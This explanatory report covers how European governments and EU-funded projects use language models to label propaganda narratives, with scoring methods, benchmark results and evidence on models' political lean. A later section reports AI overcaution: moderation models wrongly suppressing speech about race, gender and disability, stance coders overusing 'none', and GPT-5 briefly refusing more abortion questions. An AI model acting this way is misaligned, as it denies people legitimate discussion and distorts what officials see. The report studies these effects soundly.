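# Political bias when governments use language models to map narratives

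## What narrative mapping is and who does it

Narrative mapping is the practice of sorting large numbers of news articles or social media posts by the recurring claims they contain, then tracking how often each claim appears over time. In Europe, governments and the projects they fund use it mainly to watch for foreign propaganda, above all from Russia, and to see which arguments are gaining ground before an election. For a long time, people sorted the texts by hand or trained a classifier, a program that learns a fixed set of categories from many hand-sorted examples. More recently, some have turned to large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and follow written instructions. These models can sort texts in many languages without first being trained on the categories.

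Narrative mapping is politically sensitive because the claims it labels are political. A label such as "Discrediting the West" or "Criticism of climate policies" can apply to a Russian state outlet or an opposition newspaper. Some researchers and officials welcome the models because nobody could afford the work otherwise. Others expect the models to mislabel one political side more than the other. Some people object to a state drawing up a list of narratives at all, whether humans or models apply it.

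### A narrative and its neighbours

*PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2025) defines a narrative as a claim, stated or implied, that recurs within and across articles and promotes one interpretation of a running news topic. Researchers labelled its nearly 1,500 news articles in Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Russian by hand, using whole sentences where they could, such as "Ukraine is a puppet of the West". *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires a narrative label to be a statement that a reader could agree or disagree with, and general enough to cover many separate texts. "Climate solutions won't work" meets this requirement, but "Climate" does not.

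An analyst could code this invented sentence from a newspaper column in five ways: "Since the sanctions began our gas bills have doubled, and Moscow is laughing at us."

| Coding | What the analyst asks | Code for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What is it about? | Sanctions on Russia |
| Factual claim | What could somebody check? | Household gas bills have doubled since the sanctions began |
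| Stance | For or against what? | Against the sanctions |
| Propaganda technique | How does the wording persuade? | Oversimplified cause; loaded language |
| Narrative | Which recurring interpretation does it promote? | "Western sanctions will backfire" |

The narrative in the last row is a real label from *PolyNarrative*, and it is largely independent of the other codes. The sentence carries the narrative even if its claim about gas bills is true. Nikolaidis and colleagues stress that they do not treat every text with one of their labels as disinformation, since manipulative writing often mixes sound claims with false ones. A dry financial report could carry the same narrative without using any propaganda technique. The label also does not identify the writer, because a Russian state agency and a worried pensioner can write the same sentence. Whether the writer is foreign, paid or automated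 is a separate question, which the European Union covers under the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI).

### From a pile of articles to a briefing

Narrative mapping starts with someone choosing which outlets to watch and which search terms to use. For *PolyNarrative*, the team pulled articles from a news index by keyword. Software then compared each article's title and first 300 characters with key phrases, such as "Ukraine is corrupt", that mostly mirrored the list of narratives. It ranked the articles by that match combined with a score for persuasive language, and a team member read mainly the top of the ranking. This is a sensible way to find examples of each narrative, but it would be a poor basis for counting how common the narratives are, because articles were selected for resembling the list. The team warns that the collection does not represent any country's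 media. The mix of sources also matters, because an official who watches only one camp's newspapers will find only that camp's narratives. The *PolyNarrative* team used both mainstream outlets and "alternative" ones with a record of publishing misinformation, in proportions that differed widely between languages.

The next step is to write the codebook, a list of narratives with definitions and examples. Nikolaidis and colleagues began with two existing lists, one of claims common in climate change denial and one of pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, and asked media analysts to add, split, merge and reword entries. The final codebook has 11 broad narratives and 38 finer ones for the war, and 10 broad and 36 finer ones for climate. They concede that it over-represents what interests analysts at Western institutions, and the headings reflect this. The war list includes "Discrediting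 Ukraine" and "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy" but not "Discrediting Russia", and it counts any "Praise of Russia" but counts praise of the West only if it amounts to "Overpraising". That is reasonable for research on Kremlin propaganda, but if the list were used to map the whole debate about the war, it would leave most pro-Western argument unlabelled. The climate list is less lopsided because it includes "Amplifying Climate Fears", which became its most frequent label.

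Projects differ in which narratives they include. Re-Imagine Europa's *NODES*, a presentation of the first EU-funded narrative observatory, gives sample narratives from both sides of the immigration debate, such as "Immigrants are a danger to our security" and "Immigrants will pay our pensions". Vilnius University's *The First in the Baltic Region* introduces a collection of hostile propaganda texts whose narratives match threats identified by Lithuania's State Security Department.

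Somebody must then write the prompt, the instruction that tells the model what to do with each text. Small differences in the prompt have measurable effects. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the same war articles with different prompts. Its F1 score (a scale from 0 to 1, explained below) was 0.475 when the prompt contained only the names of the broad narratives, 0.359 when it contained the full guidelines that the human coders had used, and 0.432 when it contained both. Llama 3.1 is well behind current models, so the ranking of the prompts may not hold today. Even so, an engineer who picks a prompt for its overall score may unintentionally change which side's texts get a label.

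Assigning the labels requires judgement. An article can carry several narratives at once, as 44% of the climate articles and 54% of the war articles in *PolyNarrative* did. Models also invent labels that are not on the list, which the team's software deleted or corrected. Two people labelled each article, and a curator settled the final version. Coders kept confusing "Ukraine is a puppet of the West" with "The West does not care about Ukraine, only their interests", so the team chose between them by grammatical subject and applied the puppet label if Ukraine was the subject. The team scored the models against the curators' decisions, so a label that reflected a curator's political blind spot would count as correct.

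A list cannot contain narratives that nobody foresaw, so some researchers let software propose new ones. In the method that Upravitelev and colleagues examine, a language model extracts separate claims from each document. Software converts each claim into a string of numbers so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers, a clustering algorithm groups similar claims, and the model summarizes each cluster in one sentence. The results depend heavily on the minimum cluster size. At the default of 25 claims, 83% of the narratives proposed for the *PolyNarrative* articles concerned the war and only 2.1% the climate, though these are the collection's two main topics. With a minimum of 15, the climate share rose to about a third. At the default setting, the algorithm had discarded the smaller groups as noise. The usual automatic scores did not reveal this, and people noticed it only when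 they read the output. A different grouping method, which links related claims in a network, kept both topics at its default setting.

Upravitelev and colleagues' most telling result for political bias came from a set of 1,330 social media advertisements about climate. One proposed narrative, which summed up 99 of the advertisements, read "Market-driven energy production is superior to government regulation and restrictive environmental mandates". Ordinary centre-right parties hold this position. Two annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, judged that the narrative belonged to the field of climate obstruction and was missing from the existing lists. The team then suggested a new category, "State Regulation & Free Market". They offer it only for discussion and want a larger panel with domain experts to review such candidates first, a step that a ministry in a hurry might skip.

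After labeling the texts, analysts also have to choose what to count. In *PolyNarrative*, "Criticism of climate movement" and "Criticism of climate policies" appear in nearly the same number of paragraphs (230 and 234), but the first appears in 65 articles and the second in 102. Analysts can also count views or sources, or measure the change since last month, and each method can rank the narratives differently.

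Officials receive a chart, an alert or a paragraph in a briefing. At the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, a unit called the FIMI Situational Awareness Hub turns analysis into early warnings and coordinated responses (EEAS, 2026). The people who set the threshold for an alert and name the lines on the chart make the final decisions about how the material is presented. An official may respond differently to a rising line named "Discrediting the West" than to the same line named "Opposition to sanctions".

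### How to score a model

Suppose a human coder reads 100 articles and finds the narrative "Western sanctions will backfire" in 20 of them. A model then labels the same articles.

| | Human: present | Human: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model: absent | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the two agree: 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88%. Recall is the share of the texts with the narrative that the model found, 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of the model's labels that were right, 16 of 24, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the narrative that got the label anyway, 8 of 80, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

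F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

When a codebook has many labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each label and average the scores, so that rare narratives count as much as common ones.

Accuracy flatters a model when the narrative is rare. A program that never assigned the label at all would be 80% accurate here. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

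κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.88, and p_e is the agreement expected if both coders assigned their labels at random while keeping their own totals. Both would mark a text "present" with probability 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048 and "absent" with probability 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.608, so p_e is 0.656 and kappa is 0.224 / 0.344, about 0.65. The program that never assigns the label gets a kappa of 0. Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two coders. Human coders do not reach very high values on this kind of work. In *PolyNarrative*, alpha was 0.571 for the broad narratives and 0.480 for the finer ones, both below the customary minimum of 0.667.

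Accuracy, F1 and kappa can stay the same when errors shift from one group of texts to another. Suppose 50 of the 100 articles come from pro-government papers and 50 from opposition papers, and the narrative is present in 10 of each. If all 8 false positives fall on the opposition papers, their false-positive rate is 8 of 40, or 20%, and the rate for the pro-government papers is zero. The overall scores are the same as if the false positives were split evenly. Errors that fall more heavily on one political side are partisan skew, and errors that vary with the country or language of a text are cultural skew. To detect either one, an evaluator has to know where each text came from and calculate the error rates for each group separately. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, did this by language and found Russian-language analysis up to 9 percentage points behind English.

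### The public bodies

The largest media-monitoring system in this group is the European Commission's Europe Media Monitor, built by its science service, the Joint Research Centre. It covers more than 20,000 websites and processes about 500,000 pages a day in 80 languages, according to the Centre's *Text Mining and Analysis Competence Centre* page. The Centre says it uses large language models, for tasks including sentiment analysis and misinformation detection. It also describes research on persuasion techniques, conspiracy theories and polarised content that is meant to extend the system, but it does not state that the Monitor assigns narrative labels in daily operation. A researcher at the Centre co-wrote *PolyNarrative*, which shows interest in narrative labelling but does not show that officials receive it as a routine service.

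The better documented cases of narrative mapping in the full sense are the "narrative observatories", consortia that the European Commission funds but does not run. The series began with the Commission's call for proposals, *European Narrative Observatory to fight Disinformation post-COVID 19* (2022), for a project to trace where narratives come from and map the sources and main actors that spread them. NODES, the first observatory, covered migration, climate change and Covid-19. PROMPT followed. Its intended products include a refined language model, a dashboard for monitoring narratives and training for civil society, according to Rīga Stradiņš University (RSU) in Latvia, one of the partners.

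PROMPT's team described its plans in EJO's *New pilot-project PROMPT seeks to identify and analyse the emergence of disinformation* (2025), an interview on the website of the European Journalism Observatory. The project covered France, Italy, Romania and the Baltic region, in eight languages including English and Russian. The Commission, which funded the project, chose its three subjects before any researcher wrote a codebook: the war in Ukraine, the rights of LGBTQIA+ people and the 2024 European elections. The intended users were journalists and activists, though the invitation to the final event, opsci.ai's *European Narrative Observatory 2nd ed. Closing* (2026), also mentions policy-makers.

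PROMPT used language models to label posts. Maria Hul, a junior researcher at opsci, the company that led the project, describes the process in *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis* (2025). Several models received each post with a standard prompt that contained the codebook, and filled in more than 20 fields, including narrative, persuasion technique, emotion and whether the content was verifiable. Hul's example is the post "The vaccine was rushed. No one knows what's really in it." A good prompt should yield health authorities as the target, the risk of experimental vaccines as the narrative, and distrust and fear as the emotions. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same post, and labelling millions of posts could cost thousands of euros. The team responded by cutting the number of categories and checking the models' majority vote by hand, especially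 in the less widely used languages.

Hul drew the experiment's posts from EUvsDisinfo, the EU's public database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. Nearly every post in such a sample should get some label, so the test can show how often models miss a narrative but gives little evidence of how often they would wrongly assign one to an ordinary citizen's complaint. PROMPT still went on to publish findings. EJO's *“Protecting Children”, Defending the Nation* reports storylines against LGBTQ+ people in posts from X, Facebook and Instagram in spring and summer 2025, and describes them as one recurring pattern that adapts to each new event.

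The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) runs EUvsDisinfo, which held more than 19,500 cases at the end of 2025. EEAS does a good deal of narrative analysis, but it names no language model among the tools for its own coding in its review of that year. It is also unclear whether Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), a working body of the country's National Security and Defense Council, uses one. In *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a joint study with EEAS, the CCD reports that its "detection tool" found 244,000 publications about Ukraine's accession to the EU between January 2025 and May 2026, with 1.39 billion views. The CCD clustered the Russian messaging into four blocks, such as "EU integration disguises external control" and "Ukraine is incompatible with EU values". The two bodies mention only monitoring tools and manual collection in their note on method, so a language model,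 an older clustering program or human analysts could have produced the blocks.

The Center says, for example, that the narrative block on EU values rests partly on real problems with reform that are selectively amplified. It asks for a clear distinction between legitimate criticism and coordinated manipulation, but an outsider cannot check how well the tool draws that distinction.

Lithuania has gone furthest in publishing the design of a system for the authorities. Its AICP-FIMI project aims to protect elections by finding bots (automated accounts) and troll farms (groups of people who post under false identities on instruction) and by warning the authorities early. MRU's *Architecture* (2026), a design document from Mykolas Romeris University, describes a platform that collects posts and news in real time and analyses the text for topics, sentiment and the names of people and organisations.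 The platform then looks for coordinated behaviour in the network of contacts between accounts, and sends alerts and reports to a dashboard. If it flags an account, it must show the reason on screen, for example more than 500 posts an hour combined with a central position in the network.

AICP-FIMI is a borderline case because topic detection is not narrative mapping by the definition above, and most of the design concerns the behaviour of accounts. MRU calls for cooperating software agents, logs of their reasoning steps and a second model to check the reports against the sources. Features like these make little sense without a language model, but the document names none. Most of the document lists what the platform "must" do, whereas the Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Kaunas says the real-time system's developers have already built it. MRU's companion legal study, *Regulatory Mapping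 and Related Analysis*, treats the output as risk indicators for human assessment and warns that the system could misclassify lawful political speech.

A separate Lithuanian project, which the government commissioned for 2023 to 2026, is developing ways to recognize propaganda in texts automatically. Vilnius University describes its methods as hybrid machine learning, which may or may not include a language model. Britain has its own monitoring system, the Counter Disinformation Data Platform.

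Less is documented outside Europe, and it mostly concerns monitoring in a wider sense. European literature treats China and Russia mainly as producers of narratives, as in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a study of the two countries' approaches. However, Chinese authorities also monitor opinion on a large scale. In February 2025 OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from China, whose users were working on code for an AI tool to collect posts on Western platforms about protests. The users said the tool was meant to pass reports to the Chinese authorities. It searched for calls to demonstrate, which is quite different from sorting texts by a codebook of narratives.

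India's information ministry planned a "social media communication hub" to follow online opinion, but withdrew the plan in 2018 after a challenge in the Supreme Court. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked foreign propaganda until its mandate lapsed in December 2024. Each program was meant to monitor political speech, but neither is a documented case of a government using a language model to label it.

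## The case for letting language models do the coding

Supporters of using language models for this work point to the scale and speed of foreign manipulation. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents in 2025, which ran through about 10,500 websites and social media channels. It attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China, and says the other 65%, which it could not attribute, showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Nearly half the incidents were tied to a particular event, such as an election, so a government that needs weeks to code the texts may get its answer after the vote. Incidents involving AI rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025. The perpetrators use AI to write in bulk and to put the same message into many languages, though the EEAS adds that much of the output is poor and few people engage with it.

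These figures have limits, most of which EEAS states itself. It does not monitor every region or language, and 88% of the recorded activity was on X, partly because data from X are easier to obtain. It also defines an incident by deceptive behaviour, so the count measures foreign operations, not how widely their arguments circulate. The 540 incidents comprised about 43,000 posts, videos and other items, or roughly 118 a day, which a modest team could read. But finding those items, or learning how many ordinary newspapers repeat the same claims, means searching more material than any team could read, such as the pages that pass through the Commission's Europe Media Monitor every day.

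Human coding is slow even on a small scale. For the fewer than 1,500 articles in *PolyNarrative*, Nikolaidis and colleagues needed a separate team of coders for each language. The coders could not memorize all the narratives, so the researchers set up the software to show only the fine narratives under the broad ones a coder had already picked. A model can apply the same written instruction to a hundred thousand articles without fatigue. Anyone with the instruction can read it, object to a definition, change it and run the whole collection again without paying coders a second time.

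Coding text with language models is cheap. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade, over up to two centuries. This took about 1,600 requests and a few hours, and cost roughly $15. Labelling narratives is a different task, but the price per request is comparable for texts of similar length. Coding millions of posts costs more, as the PROMPT team found, but paying people to do it would cost far more still.

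### How well models assign narratives

The main public test is part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same texts. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) covered narratives in online news about the war in Ukraine and climate change. The articles were in the four languages of *PolyNarrative* plus Hindi, and Stefanovitch, Mahmoud and colleagues, who wrote the coders' guidelines, count 2,419 labelled documents. The task used the *PolyNarrative* codebook, which has a Western slant. It lists 21 broad narratives and 74 fine ones in all, with an "Other" option under each broad narrative. Human coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.449 on the broad narratives and 0.388 on the fine ones.

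The winning team trained a Llama model on the labelled examples and, on the English articles, scored an F1 of 0.627 for broad narratives and 0.463 for fine ones. In this competition, F1 is calculated for each article and then averaged. If an article has two correct labels and a model returns three, only one of them right, the model scores 0.40 on that article.

Training on examples is impractical for a narrative that appeared last week, so supporters care more about zero-shot labelling, in which the model gets the codebook but no labelled texts. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) tested four open models of different sizes this way, on the English SemEval articles and on tweets by diplomats from China, Russia, the EU and the United States. The tweet collection has narratives for all four, including "The US is a force for good"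 and "China is a benevolent power", so it is less one-sided than the SemEval list. The table gives average F1 over five runs when the prompt included descriptions written by people.

| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Diplomats' tweets in English | News: broad narratives | News: fine narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | 2 | 0.353 | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| Exaone 3.5 | 7.8 | 0.535 | 0.343 | 0.212 |
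| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.593 | 0.421 | 0.286 |
| Calme 2.4 | 78 | 0.614 | 0.488 | 0.310 |

Larger models did better throughout. The scores for tweets are somewhat generous, because coders could mark a tweet as "leaning" towards a narrative, and either answer on those tweets counts as correct for half of the score.

Fraile-Hernández and colleagues raised the scores to 0.509 for broad narratives and 0.400 for fine ones by combining the models. They ran each model five times on the news articles and kept only the labels that appeared in at least 11 of the 20 answers. The score for fine narratives beat every trained system in the top ten except the winner. This was the best of many combinations they tried, so scores might be slightly lower on a new test.

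They also found that, in prompts, descriptions written by people beat descriptions written by a model in 87% of the comparisons. Given only the title of one narrative about the EU, the smallest model wrote a fluent description that merged three different narratives from the list. The models did worse when they received the full list of fine narratives at once. Calme scored 0.211 on the fine narratives that way, and 0.310 when it chose the topic first, then the broad narrative and then the fine one. The *PolyNarrative* team adopted much the same remedy for its human coders.

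In a smaller test, Calme labelled news in other languages without translation. Its scores for broad narratives were 0.41 in Hindi, 0.51 in Bulgarian, 0.53 in Portuguese and 0.60 in Russian. Each language had only 32 to 35 articles and a single run, so the ranking means little. But Calme handled all four languages without separate training for any of them.

Fraile-Hernández and colleagues chose their models by their standing in March 2025. The best current systems are far more capable, so a supporter can reasonably expect higher scores today. But better models cannot remove the ambiguity in the reference labels. For example, a senior EU official's tweet about the response to the coronavirus was labelled as an example of the narrative that the EU is "an avant-garde political actor", and only one of 160 model answers matched that label. The tweet mostly described phone calls and meetings, and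 many human readers would have agreed with the other 159 answers.

### Why scores fall as labels get finer

In *PolyNarrative*, Llama 3.1 scored 0.573 on the broad climate narratives and 0.168 on the fine ones, with the same prompt design. Part of the drop comes from having more labels to choose from. Random guessing, weighted by how common each label is, scored 0.106 on the broad narratives and 0.016 on the fine ones, so Llama did better relative to chance on the fine narratives.

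Fine narratives are also closer to one another in meaning. "West is tired of Ukraine" and "The West does not care about Ukraine, only its interests" both belong to the broad narrative "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy". A model that confuses the two still gets the broad narrative right. People make the same mistake. When two coders chose different fine narratives for a paragraph, both choices belonged to the same broad narrative 67% of the time.

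Rare labels make the problem worse, because averaging F1 over labels gives them the same weight as common ones. Only 12 articles carried any version of "Climate change is beneficial", and the fine narratives split those 12 into smaller groups.

Errors can also accumulate from one step to the next. Suppose a model picks the right topic for 90% of texts, the right broad narrative for 70% of those, and the right fine narrative for 70% of those. It gets all three right for only 44% of the texts (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 90% figure is realistic, since Fraile-Hernández and colleagues measured topic accuracy between 80% and 90%, but the 70% figures are invented.

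An agency could therefore report only the broad narratives and be right more often, but its chart would then combine quite different arguments. It would put a columnist who cites polls to argue that Western voters are tired of paying for the war in the same category as one who says the West never cared about Ukraine.

### Letting the model draft the codebook

Codebooks take a long time to write and go out of date, so supporters also value narrative mining, in which software proposes a list of narratives from the texts. Nikolaidis and colleagues hope that methods without a fixed list will eventually remove the dependence on human subjectivity.

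In *DiNaM*, Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues (2025) started from 10,493 articles by European fact-checkers. A language model first kept only the articles in which every claim examined was rated false. It then extracted each false claim, checked the extraction against the article and tried again if the check failed. Models tended to keep the correction in the claim, so a fact-check of fake pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat could yield the true claim "AI-generated images show Pope Francis in a puffy, bright white coat". The team's prompt therefore told the model to remove such corrections. The model extracted 12,286 false claims. The team then grouped and summarized them much as in the method that Upravitelev and colleagues examined, limiting each narrative to 15 words.

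The team then compared the results with about 200 narratives that experts had written by hand from fact-checks. On a measure of how closely two sets of sentences match in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match, the method scored 0.73, while two older general-purpose methods scored between 0.55 and 0.61. The experiments cost less than $100. Matching the wording of the experts' list does not show whether people would accept the new narratives or agree on which texts express them.

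Mining narratives from fact-checks has an advantage over mining them from raw news, because someone has already judged each claim false. But the list can contain only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, and only after they have finished. Political bias can still enter when the claims are generalized into a narrative. One of the mined narratives was that Leopard tanks are ineffective. False stories about destroyed tanks may well have circulated after Western countries delivered Leopards to Ukraine, but a military analyst could honestly argue that the tanks are ineffective. A ministry that used the mined list to label new articles would also label the analyst's article.

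### A system in daily use

The most fully documented working system belongs to academics, not a government. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that follows 21 large, mostly American news publishers, from Breitbart to *The Guardian*. Five times a day it records each publisher's home page and identifies the most prominent articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labels each article's topic, tone, type and political lean, scored from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). The model is not given the publisher's name, and it must write an analysis of the article before it gives a number. It also labels every sentence, and other steps group articles about the same event. Trained annotators check a random sample of the labels every day.

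The system labels lean and tone rather than narratives, but these are similar kinds of judgement. For 2024 it covered more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers. That scale let Haider and colleagues show that these publishers ran more than four times as many articles about who was winning the presidential race as about all policy topics combined.

They also asked three people to label samples of the same material independently, and compared how well the model agreed with those people to how well the people agreed with each other. For the numerical ratings, they measured agreement with Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

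| Label | Sample | Measure | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 512 articles | Cohen's kappa | 0.668 | 0.649 |
| Political lean | 50 articles | Pearson's r | 0.756 | 0.800 |
| Tone | 50 articles | Pearson's r | 0.772 | 0.786 |
| Article type | 50 articles | Cohen's kappa | 0.518 | 0.577 |
| Party mentioned | 1,011 sentences | Cohen's kappa | 0.731 | 0.685 |

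None of the differences was statistically significant. The labels were also stable. When the team ran the prompts five times on 50 articles, 35 received the same lean every time, and the rest almost always stayed within a point.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o orders American articles by political lean about as well as doctoral students in communication do. It is weaker evidence about partisan skew, because Pearson's r would not change if the model rated every article, say, two points more Republican than the people did. The 50 articles were also spread evenly from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, which makes agreement easier than on ordinary news, where more articles sit near the middle. Haider and colleagues decided not to rate the lean of single sentences because those ratings did not seem reliable. Governments that want to label social media posts could face the same problem,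 since many posts are a single sentence.

### The reply on bias

Supporters do not usually claim that models are neutral. Songhori accepts that both models and human experts are biased and asks how their biases differ. Experts' national, ideological and disciplinary biases are hard to audit because they are part of each person's private judgement. A model's instructions are written down, and an evaluator can change one thing and run them again. When Songhori had the prompts translated into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic for the countries concerned, the scores moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale.

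The same method would work for partisan skew. An evaluator could give a model the same article twice, once under the name of a pro-government newspaper and once under the name of an opposition one, and count how often the label changes. A human coder's first reading would affect the second, so a comparable test of people needs two large groups, each of which sees one version. This is the strongest part of the supporters' reply, and the test does not require correct labels. It helps the public only if somebody runs it and publishes the result.

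Songhori acknowledges that using models has drawbacks. The prompt can be inspected, but the training data that produced the bias usually cannot, and they contain too much recent, Western and English-language writing. A new version of a model can change the scores. Models that agree may share a bias because they learned from overlapping texts, and a model cannot be held accountable for a judgement as a named expert can. Songhori therefore recommends using models to do a first pass and find the disputed cases, which experts should then decide.

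Haider and colleagues try to reduce the problem by asking the model simpler questions, about an article's topic, its tone and which party it favours. They don't ask whether the article is biased, because that requires a view of what an unbiased article would have said. They expect that a Democrat and a Republican could agree that an article is about the economy, sounds positive and favours the Democrats, even if they disagree about whether it is fair. They admit that they cannot rule out that GPT-4o and their human raters share a political lean. They also report that GPT-4o tends to rate articles that support social justice movements as Democratic, even when the articles take no side between the parties.

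Their approach suits some narrative labels better than others. People with opposite politics could probably agree on whether an article contains "Criticism of climate policies". "Downplaying climate change" and "Overpraising the West" are harder to agree on, because a coder first has to decide how much alarm or praise the facts deserve.

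## The case that model bias will distort the map

Critics argue that a language model has a political slant before any official writes a codebook, and that this slant affects labels that call for judgement. Because a single model labels the whole collection, its slant distorts every line on the chart, and adding more articles does not average it out. On a team of human coders, one person's slant distorts only part of the work, and a colleague with other views may notice it.

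### How a slant could reach one label

Suppose a farmer writes in a local newspaper: "The new diesel tax will close family farms and won't cool the planet by a hundredth of a degree." In the *PolyNarrative* codebook, this fits "Criticism of climate policies". The farmer does not discuss how serious climate change is, so on a strict reading the column should not also get "Downplaying climate change", which would group the farmer with people who dismiss the science. A model could add that label for several reasons.

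In the first stage of training, a model learns which words and ideas tend to occur together in a very large body of text. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it covered lean economically left and socially libertarian, and attributes this to online material, particularly from Western sources, in which progressive views are common. If remarks like the farmer's appear there mostly inside articles that rebut climate denial, the model may associate them with denial, without anyone intending it. The evidence that the lean comes from this stage is indirect. The paper infers it from the similarity of the models' scores, but models from different companies also go through similar later training, which could explain the similarity too.

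In that later stage, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe the transfer of raters' Western liberal values to the model as the dominant explanation for the left lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligning a model with the values developers want pulls it to the left as a side effect. If raters kept preferring answers that stressed the urgency of climate change, the model could have learned to treat a lack of urgency as downplaying. Developers can also use this stage to reduce a slant. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes rewarding its models for answers that do not identify them as conservative or liberal.

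Developers also train models to handle harmful content cautiously. Metaxa and Engler report in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that models used for content moderation wrongly suppress speech about race, gender, religion and similar categories more often than other speech. In one example, a model flagged posts about disability as a self-harm risk. A model trained to be cautious about misinformation might label the farmer's column "downplaying".

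Caution can also lead a model to record no stance where a human coder sees one. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three open models with human coders on tweets about abortion. The coders labelled 67.5% of the tweets "against", while Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. All three models used "none" too often. A chart based on Zephyr's labels would understate opposition to abortion by about 40 percentage points. However, because two-thirds of the tweets were "against", these totals do not show whether the models miss stances equally on both sides.

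A model's caution can change from week to week, too. Metaxa and a team of researchers send the same questions to commercial models every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, they saw GPT-5 refuse more questions about abortion, then return to its usual rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler do not claim to know the cause. A government using a model to chart abortion narratives could mistake a change like that for a change in public debate.

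Names and outlets can also bias a model's reading. If the prompt includes the newspaper's name, and that newspaper often publishes climate sceptics, a model may use the association to fill in what the column leaves open. Many human readers would do the same. The guess is reasonable for the newspaper's columns in general but unfair to this farmer. Haider and colleagues withhold the publisher's name from GPT-4o, but this removes only some of the cues, because the text may still mention a party leader or use a phrase typical of one camp.

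Finally, the wording of the prompt can affect the labels. "Which disinformation narrative does this text contain?" implies that there is one, while "Which of these claims, if any, does the writer make?" allows for none. In the abortion test, Mistral's share of "against" labels rose from 43.9% to 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Officials may not see the whole prompt, because developers often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's own. Metaxa and Engler say that companies are inconsistent about disclosing changes to it.

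These effects may offset each other, since caution could lead a model to drop the label that its training texts had made more likely. Knowing that a model leans left is therefore not enough to predict how it will label the farmer's column.

### How far current models lean

Many researchers have measured models' political lean with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001. Respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements and receive an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Debevc and colleagues gave the test in 14 languages to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and option order, because any of these can change a model's score. Language alone often changed the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

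After averaging, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −2.73 on the economic scale. The largest Gemma's most likely answer was the left-wing one on 71% of the economic statements, and the largest Qwen's on 67%. The smallest Gemma scored near the centre only because its answers had almost nothing to do with the statements. Random answers average to zero on this test, so a score near zero does not show that a model is moderate.

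Debevc and colleagues also instructed the models to answer as a centrist. For the largest Gemma, the results were:

| Share of statements | No instruction | Told to be a centrist |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: "strongly" agree or disagree | 61% | 21% |
| Social: "strongly" agree or disagree | 57% | 26% |
| Economic: answer on the left-wing side | 71% | 64% |
| Social: answer on the libertarian side | 70% | 71% |

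The instruction made the answers much milder but hardly changed their direction. An agency that adds "be neutral" to its prompt might get a similar result.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* concedes that many earlier studies used poor methods, but finds the number of papers that agree convincing. Agreement counts for less when the studies share a flawed questionnaire. The averaged results from Debevc and colleagues are better evidence, though only for two families of open models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral.

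Some tests are closer to work with news. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT by asking them for neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets, then measuring how similar each summary was to left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini's summaries were the most similar to both sides, which the researchers took as a sign of quality. But summaries could also score higher on this measure just by containing more detail.

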